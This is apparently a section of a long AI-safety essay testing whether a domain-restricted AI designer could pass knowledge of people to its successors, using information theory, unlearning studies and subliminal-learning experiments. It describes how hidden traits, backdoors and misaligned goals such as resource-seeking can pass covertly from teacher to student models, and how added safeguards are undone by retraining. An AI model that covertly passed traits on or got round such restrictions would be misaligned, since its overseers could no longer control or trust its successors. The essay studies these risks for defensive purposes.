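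Coding agents' estimated success depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the report sampled, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights about pre-training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

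People were also still directing much of the work. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes people setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

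Agents at companies other than OpenAI also do this kind of work. The Rundown AI also reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, but had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

These agents show what AI designers can do, but they learned from human text, so they are not evidence of what an ignorant system could do. An ignorant system could not take instructions in the same way, because following a request such as "find out why last night's run went wrong" requires understanding what the researcher means and wants. Its operators would have to turn each task into a formal problem, which is easy when the task is to reduce a particular error within a fixed budget but hard when it is to find something worth trying.

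However, the agents' weaknesses do not seem to come from a lack of knowledge about psychology. Their poor judgement about experiments may come from a poor understanding of how networks learn, which an AI could improve without learning anything about people. The evidence from OpenAI therefore doesn't establish how much a restricted designer's ignorance would hinder it.

### What people would have to supply

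Every search described so far used a score that a program could calculate, but general-purpose AI has needed more than that. Developers train leading systems on human language, refine them with human feedback and check them with tests that people wrote. A restricted designer cannot judge any of this, so it cannot tell a good summary from a bad one or notice that its new learner is very good at chemistry but very bad at sarcasm. Chen and colleagues had trouble using small tasks to find optimisers that also worked on large ones. A restricted designer would face a wider gap, because it would have to develop its learner on technical data for use in human conversation.

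This is a serious objection to the idea that an ignorant system could produce a finished, useful assistant on its own, but operators can supply the missing parts afterwards. Laboratories already have text, tests, and people to rate answers. In the protein example, the engineer needed only a good sequence learner from the STEM AI and found the web text elsewhere.

Operators could also help during the design process by training each candidate learner on web text and sending the designer only its error rate. The designer could then improve how its learner handles language without seeing any of the text. The error rates would contain a little information about the people who wrote the text, slightly weakening the restriction. The designer could learn hardly any psychology from a few hundred error rates, but it could still use them to find learners that are good at modelling people.

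However, the more the operators supply, the less of the result is due to the restricted designer, whose contribution would be a learner that achieves more with the same data and computing power. Such gains can vary, as they did with Lion, which greatly reduced the computation needed for some tasks but made no clear difference on others.

The first premise is therefore well supported for parts of a training recipe. Simple search programs have found optimisers and update rules that work beyond the tasks used to find them. The evidence is weaker for a whole general-purpose system. AutoML-Zero was limited to images and DiscoRL to games, so neither shows that a learner developed without human data would excel at human language. A much more capable scientific AI could probably go further, since the relevant mathematics is the same, but this is an extrapolation.

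### Designing one's own kind without knowing it

A bar on self-models is even less of an obstacle to designing AI. For example, the operators of a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements, might want a better one. They could give it this problem: find a program that proves as many statements as possible from a given list, using at most a million steps on each. A separate program checks every proof, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

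The prover tries various designs. Blind search wastes nearly all its steps, whereas a program that learns from old proofs which step to try next does much better. The prover refines this second design and returns it. The prover is itself a program of this kind, but it has described a better one without knowing this, because neither the problem nor the solution refers to the prover.

A self-model would still help the prover, because it could start from its own code, examine the kinds of statement it usually fails to prove, or copy its own weights into the new system. But the operators can largely compensate for not having one by giving the prover a folder of existing provers to improve, including its own code, labelled "program 17". It could then rewrite its own code without recognising it.

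This makes a rule against self-models hard to write. Program 17 describes the prover's own workings, so it arguably counts as a self-model even though the prover doesn't connect it with itself. A rule that forbids only making that connection would allow the prover to improve its own code. A rule that forbids descriptions of any similar system would stop the prover from studying theorem provers, and would stop an AI made of neural networks from studying neural networks. The second rule would give more protection, but it would put a large part of computer science off limits.

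Searches for learning algorithms have worked without self-reference. Some early researchers looked for programs that could improve themselves, but Real and colleagues "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement" and looked only for programs that could learn. Their evolutionary search changed thousands of candidate programs per second and did not need to represent the search procedure.

Even repeated improvement doesn't require a self-model if the operators ask each new prover to design the next. No prover would need to know that it belonged to a series. A system without a self-model might never start such a series by itself, which is some protection, but only as long as the operators don't start one.

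## Why architectures and learning algorithms do not carry their designer's ignorance

The argument's second premise is that a system's restriction does not carry over into its designs. A learner gets its facts from its data, so a design can contain no facts about people and still produce a learner that is good at acquiring them. Information theory gives an exact version of this claim and shows where it stops being exact.

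### Counting what a successor can know

The *mutual information* between two things is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A note recording how the coin fell shares one bit with the toss, while a note about something unrelated shares none.

Let H be some set of facts about people, D everything that went into the restricted designer, and A the design that came out. Suppose that A depends on H only through D, so the designer had no other access to the facts. The *data-processing inequality* then sets a limit:

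I(H;A) ≤ I(H;D)

Here I(H;A) is the mutual information between the facts and the design. However cleverly the designer processes its inputs, its design cannot be more informative about people than those inputs were. The proof is short. What D and A together reveal about H does not depend on which of them one reads first, so

I(H;D) + I(H;A|D) = I(H;A) + I(H;D|A)

I(H;A|D) is the information about H that the design A adds for someone who already knows the inputs D. It is zero because the design comes only from those inputs. I(H;D|A) cannot be negative, so I(H;A) cannot exceed I(H;D).

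A successor S has a further source if someone trains it on new data X, such as the web text in the protein example. The same reasoning gives

I(H;S) ≤ I(H;A) + I(H;X|A)

The designer's ignorance keeps I(H;A), the information about H contained in the design, small, but it does not limit I(H;X|A), the information about H that the new data add once the design is known.

For example, suppose H is 1,000 yes-or-no facts about people, each as unpredictable as a separate coin toss, and a corpus of human text reveals 600 of them.

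| What the designer's inputs reveal | Most a successor can hold if trained only on the designer's output | Most it can hold if also trained on the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0 bits | 600 bits |
| 20 bits | 20 bits | 620 bits |

These are upper limits. The successor reaches 600 only if it learns well and its weights have enough capacity, and it reaches 620 only if none of the 20 leaked facts are among the 600 in the corpus. If all 20 are, the limit is still 600.

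The middle column is encouraging for domain restriction, because without new data the limit stays the same after any number of generations. But one corpus is enough to remove the limit, and then it makes almost no difference whether the designer knew 0 facts or 20.

The restriction would survive training on the corpus only if a filter removed facts about people. The designer could hardly build such a filter on purpose, because its builders have withheld the knowledge it would need to recognise those facts.

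D must include more than the training data. The people who built the designer chose its architecture, the problems it was given and the feedback it received, and each choice may reveal something about them. The implicit human models that Kumar and Garrabrant described are leaks of this kind, so a real designer is more likely to be in the table's second row than its first.

### How short a general learner can be

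The design of a learner can be very small compared with what it learns. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a 200-line Python program that trains and runs a small language model without any outside machine-learning library. It includes the transformer architecture, gradient calculation, the optimiser, the training loop and text generation.

Karpathy, a computer scientist, trained a model with 4,192 weights on about 32,000 first names. The weights start as random numbers, and training takes about a minute on a laptop. At first the model's predictions are no better than random guesses among 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for where a name begins or ends. After 1,000 training steps, they are about as uncertain as a random guess among 11. The model then generates plausible new names such as "kamon" and "karia".

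Karpathy notes that the same code trains a model to generate city names or short poems if someone replaces the file of names with a file of those.

A toy that invents names is far from a system that understands people, but the proportions of code to text are similar for a larger model. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes another Karpathy project, which covers every stage of building a simple chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code. With about $100 of rented computing, the code trains a model with 561 million weights on 24 gigabytes of text and some smaller collections of examples. The text is roughly 70,000 times as large as the code. When Willison asked one of these models about dogs, it answered as a vet who had helped many pet owners, drawing on what it had learned about vets and pet owners from the text.

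A design also cannot carry more bits of information about people than there are bits in its file. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes an image-recognition architecture, close to the best of its time, that can be written in only 280 characters with a standard software library, or 2,240 bits at eight bits a character. The chatbot's 561 million weights, at 16 bits each, can hold about nine billion bits.

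The ideal case is *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), it formally solves the problem of predicting a sequence when the predictor does not know in advance how likely the possible explanations are. For a sequence of zeros and ones, it works as follows:

1. Consider every program that a general-purpose computer could run. Give a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The programs are in a format that keeps the total weight at or below 1.
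2. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the symbols seen so far.
3. Let the remaining programs vote on the next symbol according to their weights, and predict the winner.
4. Observe the actual symbol and return to step 2.

Suppose a 5,000-bit program generates the sequence. Whenever the method predicts wrongly, the programs that predicted the wrong symbol had at least half of the remaining weight, and the method discards them all. Each mistake therefore cuts the total weight by at least half. The total can never fall below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰, because the method never discards the program that generates the sequence. So the method makes at most 5,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

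Nothing in these steps refers to people, or to any other subject. Someone has to choose only the general-purpose computer, and it can be tiny. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Gregory Chaitin wrote one in 26 characters (182 bits) of his own version of LISP, not counting the interpreter. Given enough human text, Solomonoff induction would learn about the people who wrote it the same way it would learn about tides.

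Nobody can run it, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever produce another symbol. Practical learners have to take shortcuts, and the shortcuts might suit some subjects better than others.

### A learner built for physics

Every learner makes assumptions about its data. A designer that knows only physics might build in the assumption that nearby things affect each other most, or that the same laws hold everywhere, and its successor might then be bad at learning about people. The successor would have accidentally inherited the designer's ignorance, and some well-known theorems seem to support this possibility.

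The *no-free-lunch theorems* concern what a learner can achieve across all possible problems. Suppose a learner must sort 12 objects into two classes and has seen the correct answers for ten. There are four ways to classify the other two. If all four are equally likely, the ten known answers do not help, and any method gets half of the remaining objects right on average. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all such two-class problems. Another version of the theorem shows that every learner does badly on some task that a different learner does perfectly.

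Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every possible set of answers, and almost all of these have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data, by contrast, are full of regularities that a short program could describe, and that neural networks favour such regularities whatever the subject. They tested this with a convolutional network, which is designed for images on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. They gave it tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and whether people click on things, with each column turned into a pixel. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no particular connection.

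Even before training, when its weights were random, the early language model GPT-2 was far more likely to produce simple repeating sequences than complicated ones. This bias towards simplicity therefore came from its architecture and the way its weights were initialised.

The click data are especially relevant because they record human behaviour, and a network designed for photographs could learn from them. But people designed that network, and predicting clicks takes much less understanding of people than holding a conversation does. The learning rule that Oh and colleagues' search discovered also worked in environments the search had never included, though all of them were games or simulated worlds. This evidence doesn't guarantee that a learner designed for physics would be good at psychology, but it makes it unlikely that such a learner couldn't learn psychology at all.

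Operators can also correct a poor fit by trying several designs on human data and keeping the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 test examples to choose among 100 million models, the winner's measured accuracy would very probably be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. Training that many large models would be too expensive, but the estimate would be at least as reliable for someone comparing a few dozen. Choosing one design out of 100 million also adds fewer than 27 bits of information about people to the design, because 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any one of them.

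Some architectures have permanent limits. Standard transformers do a bounded amount of computation on each input, and Goldblum and colleagues cite evidence that they struggle with simple recursive problems, in which a pattern contains smaller copies of itself. A successor could inherit such a limit from its design, and more data would not remove it. But the limit would affect recursive problems in chemistry and programming as well as in psychology, so it would be a poor way to restrict only the successor's understanding of people.

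The objection holds only in that a learner with unsuitable assumptions may need more text or computing power to reach the same level. That could delay a dangerous successor or make it too expensive to build.

### What mutual information leaves out

Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard it is to extract a fact from data. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decode the messages, so they have as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text does, even though they are almost useless to a real eavesdropper.

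Xu and colleagues therefore define *usable information* relative to the set of prediction methods an observer can use. They measure how much better the best of these methods can predict the plans with the messages than without them. Decoding the messages increases usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a more careful account, in which processing makes existing information easier to use but creates no new information.

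A strong reasoner therefore cannot extract 30 bits from a 20-bit leak, but it may find 20 bits where its overseers found none. If overseers test the designer's inputs by training a small model to predict facts about people from them, and the small model fails, the inputs may still contain information that a stronger model could use. The limits in the table depend on the true size of the leak, which may be impossible to measure.

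*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that how much information a learner can use depends on its built-in assumptions and the range of patterns it can represent. A mediocre learner might extract 100 of the corpus's 600 bits about people, while a better design might extract 500. The designer would then have added 400 bits to the successor's knowledge of people without knowing any of them.

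An AI can work out some facts without any data, so withholding data does not hide them. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that must never know whether 333 is prime could work it out from the digits. The answer could not have been otherwise, so it has no uncertainty for mutual information to measure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess but no human games and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. It learned openings, tactics and the relative value of the pieces. Under classical information theory, it gained almost no information, because a short program and a lot of computing produced everything it learned.

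They propose a measure called *epiplexity*, which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing can learn from data. Consider every program P that can predict the data within a given time limit, and find the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(data)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and E[log₂ 1/P(data)] is the average number of extra bits needed to specify the data given the program. The epiplexity is the length of the best program. The extra bits measure what still looks random to that observer.

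Finzi and colleagues tested this on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. At every step, a rule determines each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied each rule 48 times and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. One rule produced patterns so regular that the networks soon had nothing left to learn. On a second rule, the networks made no progress. On a third, they improved slowly and kept improving with more compute, because the rule produced structures they could learn to recognise. The three rules are almost equally short, so a program's length is a poor guide to how much a limited learner can learn from its output.

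In principle, a restricted designer could work out human psychology as AlphaZero worked out chess, by simulating a world from the laws of physics in which something like people evolves. Finzi and colleagues think that simulating natural data from physical laws probably takes more computing than any physically possible observer could have. Even a perfect simulation of evolution would not reveal which languages people on Earth speak or what a particular auditor likes to see in a report, because those facts depend on accidents of history. The data-processing inequality applies to them in full.

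However, a system could discover general facts about strategy through mathematics. By studying games with hidden information, for example, it could discover bluffing without having heard of anyone who bluffs. This is a gap in domain restriction, but it doesn't refute the second premise. If the designer can derive something about people's behaviour by reasoning, its successor may start with more knowledge than the table allows.

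### Facts that a design does contain

Designs can contain facts about the problems their designers worked on, as Real and colleagues found in their single-task search. Ordinary training recipes also contain traces of their data. Karpathy notes that large language models read common pieces of text rather than single letters, as his small model does. Developers compile the list of about 100,000 pieces by counting what occurs most often in a sample. He adds that the best optimiser settings depend partly on the mix of data.

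A list of common word pieces reveals quite a lot about a language and a little about the people who speak it. A restricted designer could not produce one for English. It might instead supply a list suited to chemical formulas, which would make its learner inefficient on web text until someone reran the counting program on English, a routine step that needs no insight into people. A restricted designer's recipe contains only facts about the designer's tasks, so it reveals nothing about people if those tasks didn't.

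The same reasoning does not apply to the system's ignorance of itself. The inequality requires the design to depend on the hidden facts only through the designer's inputs. Facts about human customs can meet this condition, but the designer's own weights directly affect everything it produces. Its output may therefore carry information about its workings even if it has no self-model, much as handwriting can identify a writer who has never thought about it. A successor might absorb some of this information, but to model itself it would mainly need facts about its own construction and situation, which its designer may never have had.

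Ignorance about people is therefore a property of data and weights more than of architectures and learning algorithms, but the boundary between these categories is partly a convention. A program can contain a table of numbers, and if the table is long enough, the program is effectively a trained model. Oh and colleagues' learning rule is an intermediate case because it has its own weights, which can hold far more facts than Lion's three lines of algebra. To judge what such a rule might pass on, an overseer would have to trace the data used to produce its weights, even if the rule is called an algorithm.

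## What passes from a system to its successor through data and weights

A restricted designer might supply a dataset or trained weights for its successor, and either can carry far more of what the designer has learned than a design can. Researchers have studied this with ordinary language models by building one model from another's outputs or weights and measuring which gaps, habits and skills appear in the second. A defender of domain restriction would want the designer's gaps in knowledge to pass to the successor and stay there.

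### Gaps in knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered training data to keep language models from learning a fairly harmless part of biology that stands in for knowledge of biological weapons. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a long list. The strict version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of the remaining data.

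The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. On questions about the missing subject, they did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. They trained the models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the subject, but the models still did not readily learn it. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model can usually be undone with a few hundred steps of further training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

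Putting relevant text in the prompt worked much better. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions, each of which a non-expert could answer by reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could still use facts they didn't already know. When the researchers combined further training with supplied abstracts, every safeguard they tested failed.

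This is good evidence that a model can stay ignorant of a narrow subject, but human minds are a much broader one. The biology filter removed less than 10% of the documents, whereas almost anything people write contains some evidence of what they think and want. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Knowledge of how people react is probably closer to a general tendency, because it is spread so widely.

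The amount of new data matters too. Three hundred million tokens is about 1/1,800 of these models' earlier training data. The engineer in the protein example would use far more web text than that and start with untrained weights.

*Deep Ignorance* concerns a gap in a single model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a gap passes from one model to another. One of their experiments went as follows:

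1. Train a small language model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean.
2. Train it further so that it stops showing its Korean, for example by pushing its predictions on Korean text towards random guessing.
3. Take a new model with the same architecture and random weights, and train it to imitate the first model's outputs.
4. Train both models on Korean and compare how quickly they pick it up.

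The teacher recovered its Korean quickly, because the knowledge was still in its weights. The student learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they suppressed a model's multiplication and division but kept its addition and subtraction.

The student's protection depended on how well the researchers had suppressed the teacher's knowledge. In arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. A weaker method left the teacher with 62% on the wanted problems and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, and that teacher's student gained less protection.

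In another experiment, they trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of an English-only model almost perfectly in both languages. It still relearned Korean much faster than that model did. Two models can therefore give the same answers while one has hidden knowledge that a little training brings back. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in hundreds of small experiments, reported in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*. Almost all the methods they tried suppressed the unwanted knowledge, but further training usually restored it at once.

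There is also a middle course between copying a model's weights and starting again. Lee and colleagues damaged a copy of the suppressed model and then repaired it by imitation. The damaged weights were

(1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

where α sets how much of the original to replace and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0 the student is an exact copy, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. More damage made relearning slower but made the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing. On a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights, a milder version also slowed the relearning of dangerous knowledge, but scores on a general test fell by nearly 5%.

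These results partly support domain restriction. A gap in knowledge passes to a successor that starts with fresh weights and learns only by imitation. A STEM AI might pass on a cleaner gap than Lee and colleagues' teachers did, since those teachers had learned the material they were suppressing. But their student, though it lacked Korean, had no special resistance to learning it, and a successor that lacked knowledge of people would be just as able to learn about them from web text.

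### Students that learn more than their teachers know

A student model trained to imitate its teacher can outperform it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) made this well known with experiments in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels outperformed the weaker models.

Suppose a weak teacher labels 1,000 chess positions as won or lost and gets 200 wrong at random. A strong student trained on these labels may find the real pattern easier to learn than 200 unconnected exceptions, and so get more than 800 right. If it trains for too long, it may also memorise the exceptions. If the teacher always misjudges the same sort of endgame, the student is likely to copy the mistake, because it is also a pattern.

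*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical version. For models that predict probabilities, and under certain assumptions, it proves that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement between student and teacher is 3, the student's error is at most 7. A student that copied its teacher exactly would not improve on it. According to the theory, the student is limited mainly by the quality of the weak teacher and by the training objective, and training the student for too long is a risk.

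A successor can become more skilled than its designer, but only in subjects where the designer already has some skill. A chemistry AI with a rough grasp of reaction rates could train a successor with a better one, but if it had no skill in tact, it couldn't train a successor to be tactful.

A student can also learn things that its training data never states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) studied whether language models can infer hidden structure from training examples that each only hint at it in a different way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) describes this process, called out-of-context reasoning, as inferring a hidden fact from a dataset of purely indirect observations.

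A filter that judges one document at a time can miss what the documents reveal together. Suppose a filter deletes every statement that people sleep at night but leaves hourly records of electricity use, road traffic and hospital admissions. No single record contains the fact, but a model that has to predict all of them may still end up representing a population that is active by day and mostly inactive at night. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the records together already contained the information. The same problem arises with the training data of a restricted designer, and again with its successor's if the successor is meant to stay ignorant.

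### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of inheritance, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then train a second copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. This student becomes more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

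Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student share their starting weights, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights, on average, towards the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about (paraphrased in Chauhan and Shah, 2026, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*).

A simplified version assumes that the student is trained to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Both models start with the same weights, θ, and training has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount δ, to θ + δ. For a given input, the matrix J records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly.

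1. On this input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ.
2. The student takes one gradient step to reduce the difference. Its weights change by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.
3. To check whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by δ. The result is δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖², where ‖Jδ‖ is the length of Jδ.
4. A squared length cannot be negative. The step therefore never points away from the teacher, and it points at least partly towards it whenever their outputs differ.

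The input could be a photograph, a list of numbers or pure noise. If δ was a small gradient step that made the teacher better at some task, the student's step makes the student slightly better at that task too. But the argument requires the teacher and student to start with the same weights, because J and δ have to describe the same network. In a network with different starting weights, the 500th weight probably does a different job, so the teacher's change to it is irrelevant to the student.

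Chauhan and Shah repeated an experiment in which one network passes a skill to another through unrelated data. The teacher, a small network, had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. It learned to recognise handwritten digits using only the first ten. The student started with the same weights and was trained only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on random noise. It then recognised 54.3% of real digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing, though nobody had shown it a digit or trained its digit outputs.

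The effect disappeared when the teacher moved too far from the shared starting point. With a much higher learning rate, the teacher still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its student recognised only 10.4%. The three outputs carried almost as much information about the digits as before (1.79 bits instead of 1.84), but the student could no longer use it.

The theorem covers only one training step, while real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed the digit experiment throughout training. At 78% of steps, the change that brought the student closer to the teacher's three meaningless outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The two directions were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 would mean identical directions. When the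 researchers removed this shared part from each step, the student's accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, though it imitated the three outputs equally well. They could remove it only because they knew which trait to look for and had the digits to measure it.

The picture is less clear for language models, and studies from 2026 don't yet agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of the mechanism. The researchers found that an instruction such as "You love cats" works much like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal signals. The vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which random numbers it writes. A student model that learns to reproduce those numbers acquires a similar vector, and so also comes to favour cats. When the researchers cancelled the student's vector, more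 than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared.

The link between cats and particular numbers seems to be an accident of each model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to the weights of the model from which they made both teacher and student. If the link had been meaningful, such as nines for a cat's nine lives, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

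Nief and colleagues think the phenomenon is fragile. It depended heavily on *LoRA*, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. A student based on Alibaba's Qwen model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when its prompt began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. An untrained model did so in 8.9%. Some preferences, such as one for dolphins, didn't pass to the student at all.

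Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on some of this. They produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures, although Blank and colleagues had argued that it does not pass between models. To count as a transfer, a student's preference had to exceed that of every control student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The results for students that learned from lists of numbers were:

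| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of small research models, and the last is for transfers between Pythia and another family, OLMo. The effect can therefore occur without a shared start, but it is then usually rare and weak. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's language ability.

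Traits can pass through more than lists of numbers. When Tang and colleagues had student models write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned behaviour can also pass when the teacher only scores the student's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), traits passed through an AI judge's scores, though only for some combinations of student, trait and material.

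A dataset can also carry a trait because of how someone selected its examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that takes ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and keeps those in which a hidden instruction would most increase a model's preference for the better answer. Training on the selected pairs brings out the instructed trait, even in students based on a different model.

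*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a trait related to the teacher's more strongly than the teacher's own trait. The effect isn't limited to preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes earlier work in which it transferred capabilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off.

For a restricted designer, the main risk comes from successors that start from its own weights. If a STEM AI had developed the resource-seeking goals that Hubinger feared, a copy of it would have them too. If its operators instead started from an earlier version without those goals, training it on physics problems the AI had written might still give it those goals, even if the problems never mentioned people or plans. This extrapolates from experiments that mostly used small models and preferences for animals. A successor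 with a new architecture would be at less risk, though the results of Tang and colleagues suggest some risk would remain.

The same channel could in principle carry something useful, such as a trained refusal to write manipulative messages. But a developer could hardly rely on it, because it passes on some traits and not others, such as a love of eagles but not a love of dolphins.

### Data without people that helps a model learn language

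The experiments closest to the case of a restricted designer use data with no human content to prepare a network for human language. Researchers call this *pre-pretraining*, because it comes before the usual pre-training on text. An early example, *Injecting structural hints* (2023), trained models the size of GPT-2 first on an artificial language with a single kind of structure, then on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque, to test which structures helped.

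*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used artificial languages of this sort, including strings of brackets. Every opening bracket must eventually have a closing one, so "([()][])" is allowed and "([)" is not. To predict such strings, a network has to keep track of which brackets are still open, sometimes over a long distance. English requires similar tracking. In "the dogs that the man feeds bark", a reader has to remember "dogs" to expect "bark" and not "barks".

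Hu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary language. When they trained it on artificial language first, it predicted text just as accurately with a token budget 33% smaller. Parts of the network that formed during the first stage remained important for its grammar.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used data even further from language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule, like the rows of cells in Finzi and colleagues' experiment. Here, a small neural network with random weights supplied the rule. The researchers ran many such grids, kept those with complex patterns, and turned them into long sequences of tokens. Pre-pretraining on 164 million of these tokens improved later language modelling by up to 6% and made it up to 1.6 times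 as fast. It also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

A system that knew nothing about people could have produced either dataset. Brackets and grids contain almost no information about people, but training on them may still help a successor learn from text that does contain it. If these results held generally, a restricted designer could help build a system with models of humans sooner by supplying data that any overseer would approve as harmless.

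However, these gains have not held up well. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the cellular automata experiments and at first found a similar improvement of 5.4%. They then changed only the spread of the random numbers that fill the model's token table before training. The model that had no pre-pretraining improved by 9.0%, and pre-pretraining on automata no longer gave an advantage.

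Pre-pretraining on either brackets or automata, when added to a fixed amount of human text, helped models that then saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When pre-pretraining and human text had to share a fixed amount of computing, pre-pretraining never improved language prediction. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, rereading them was a better use of the computing. In the longest test, which trained a model with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens, the artificial data gave no advantage.

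Stern and colleagues also found that models began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as they moved on to ordinary text. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this, but it didn't make the models significantly better at language.

A restricted designer's dataset would therefore add little now, since laboratories have trillions of tokens of human text. It might matter more if someone had very little text, or if a more capable designer found better data. People also guided the choice of data in these studies. Hu and colleagues looked for artificial languages with the kinds of dependency found in human languages, and every team judged its data by how well models trained on it later predicted human text. A restricted designer could get that score only from its operators.

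Stern and colleagues' change to the starting numbers may be the more informative result. The change can be written in a few characters and contains nothing about people, yet it improved the learning of human language more than millions of tokens of artificial data did.

### What each channel carries

None of these experiments used a domain-restricted designer. Almost all the teachers in the work on suppressed knowledge and subliminal learning had learned from human text, and people wrote the programs that produced the brackets and grids. The table below therefore applies the results to restricted designers by analogy. Its entries on code are based mostly on the automated searches for learning algorithms and on limits from information theory.

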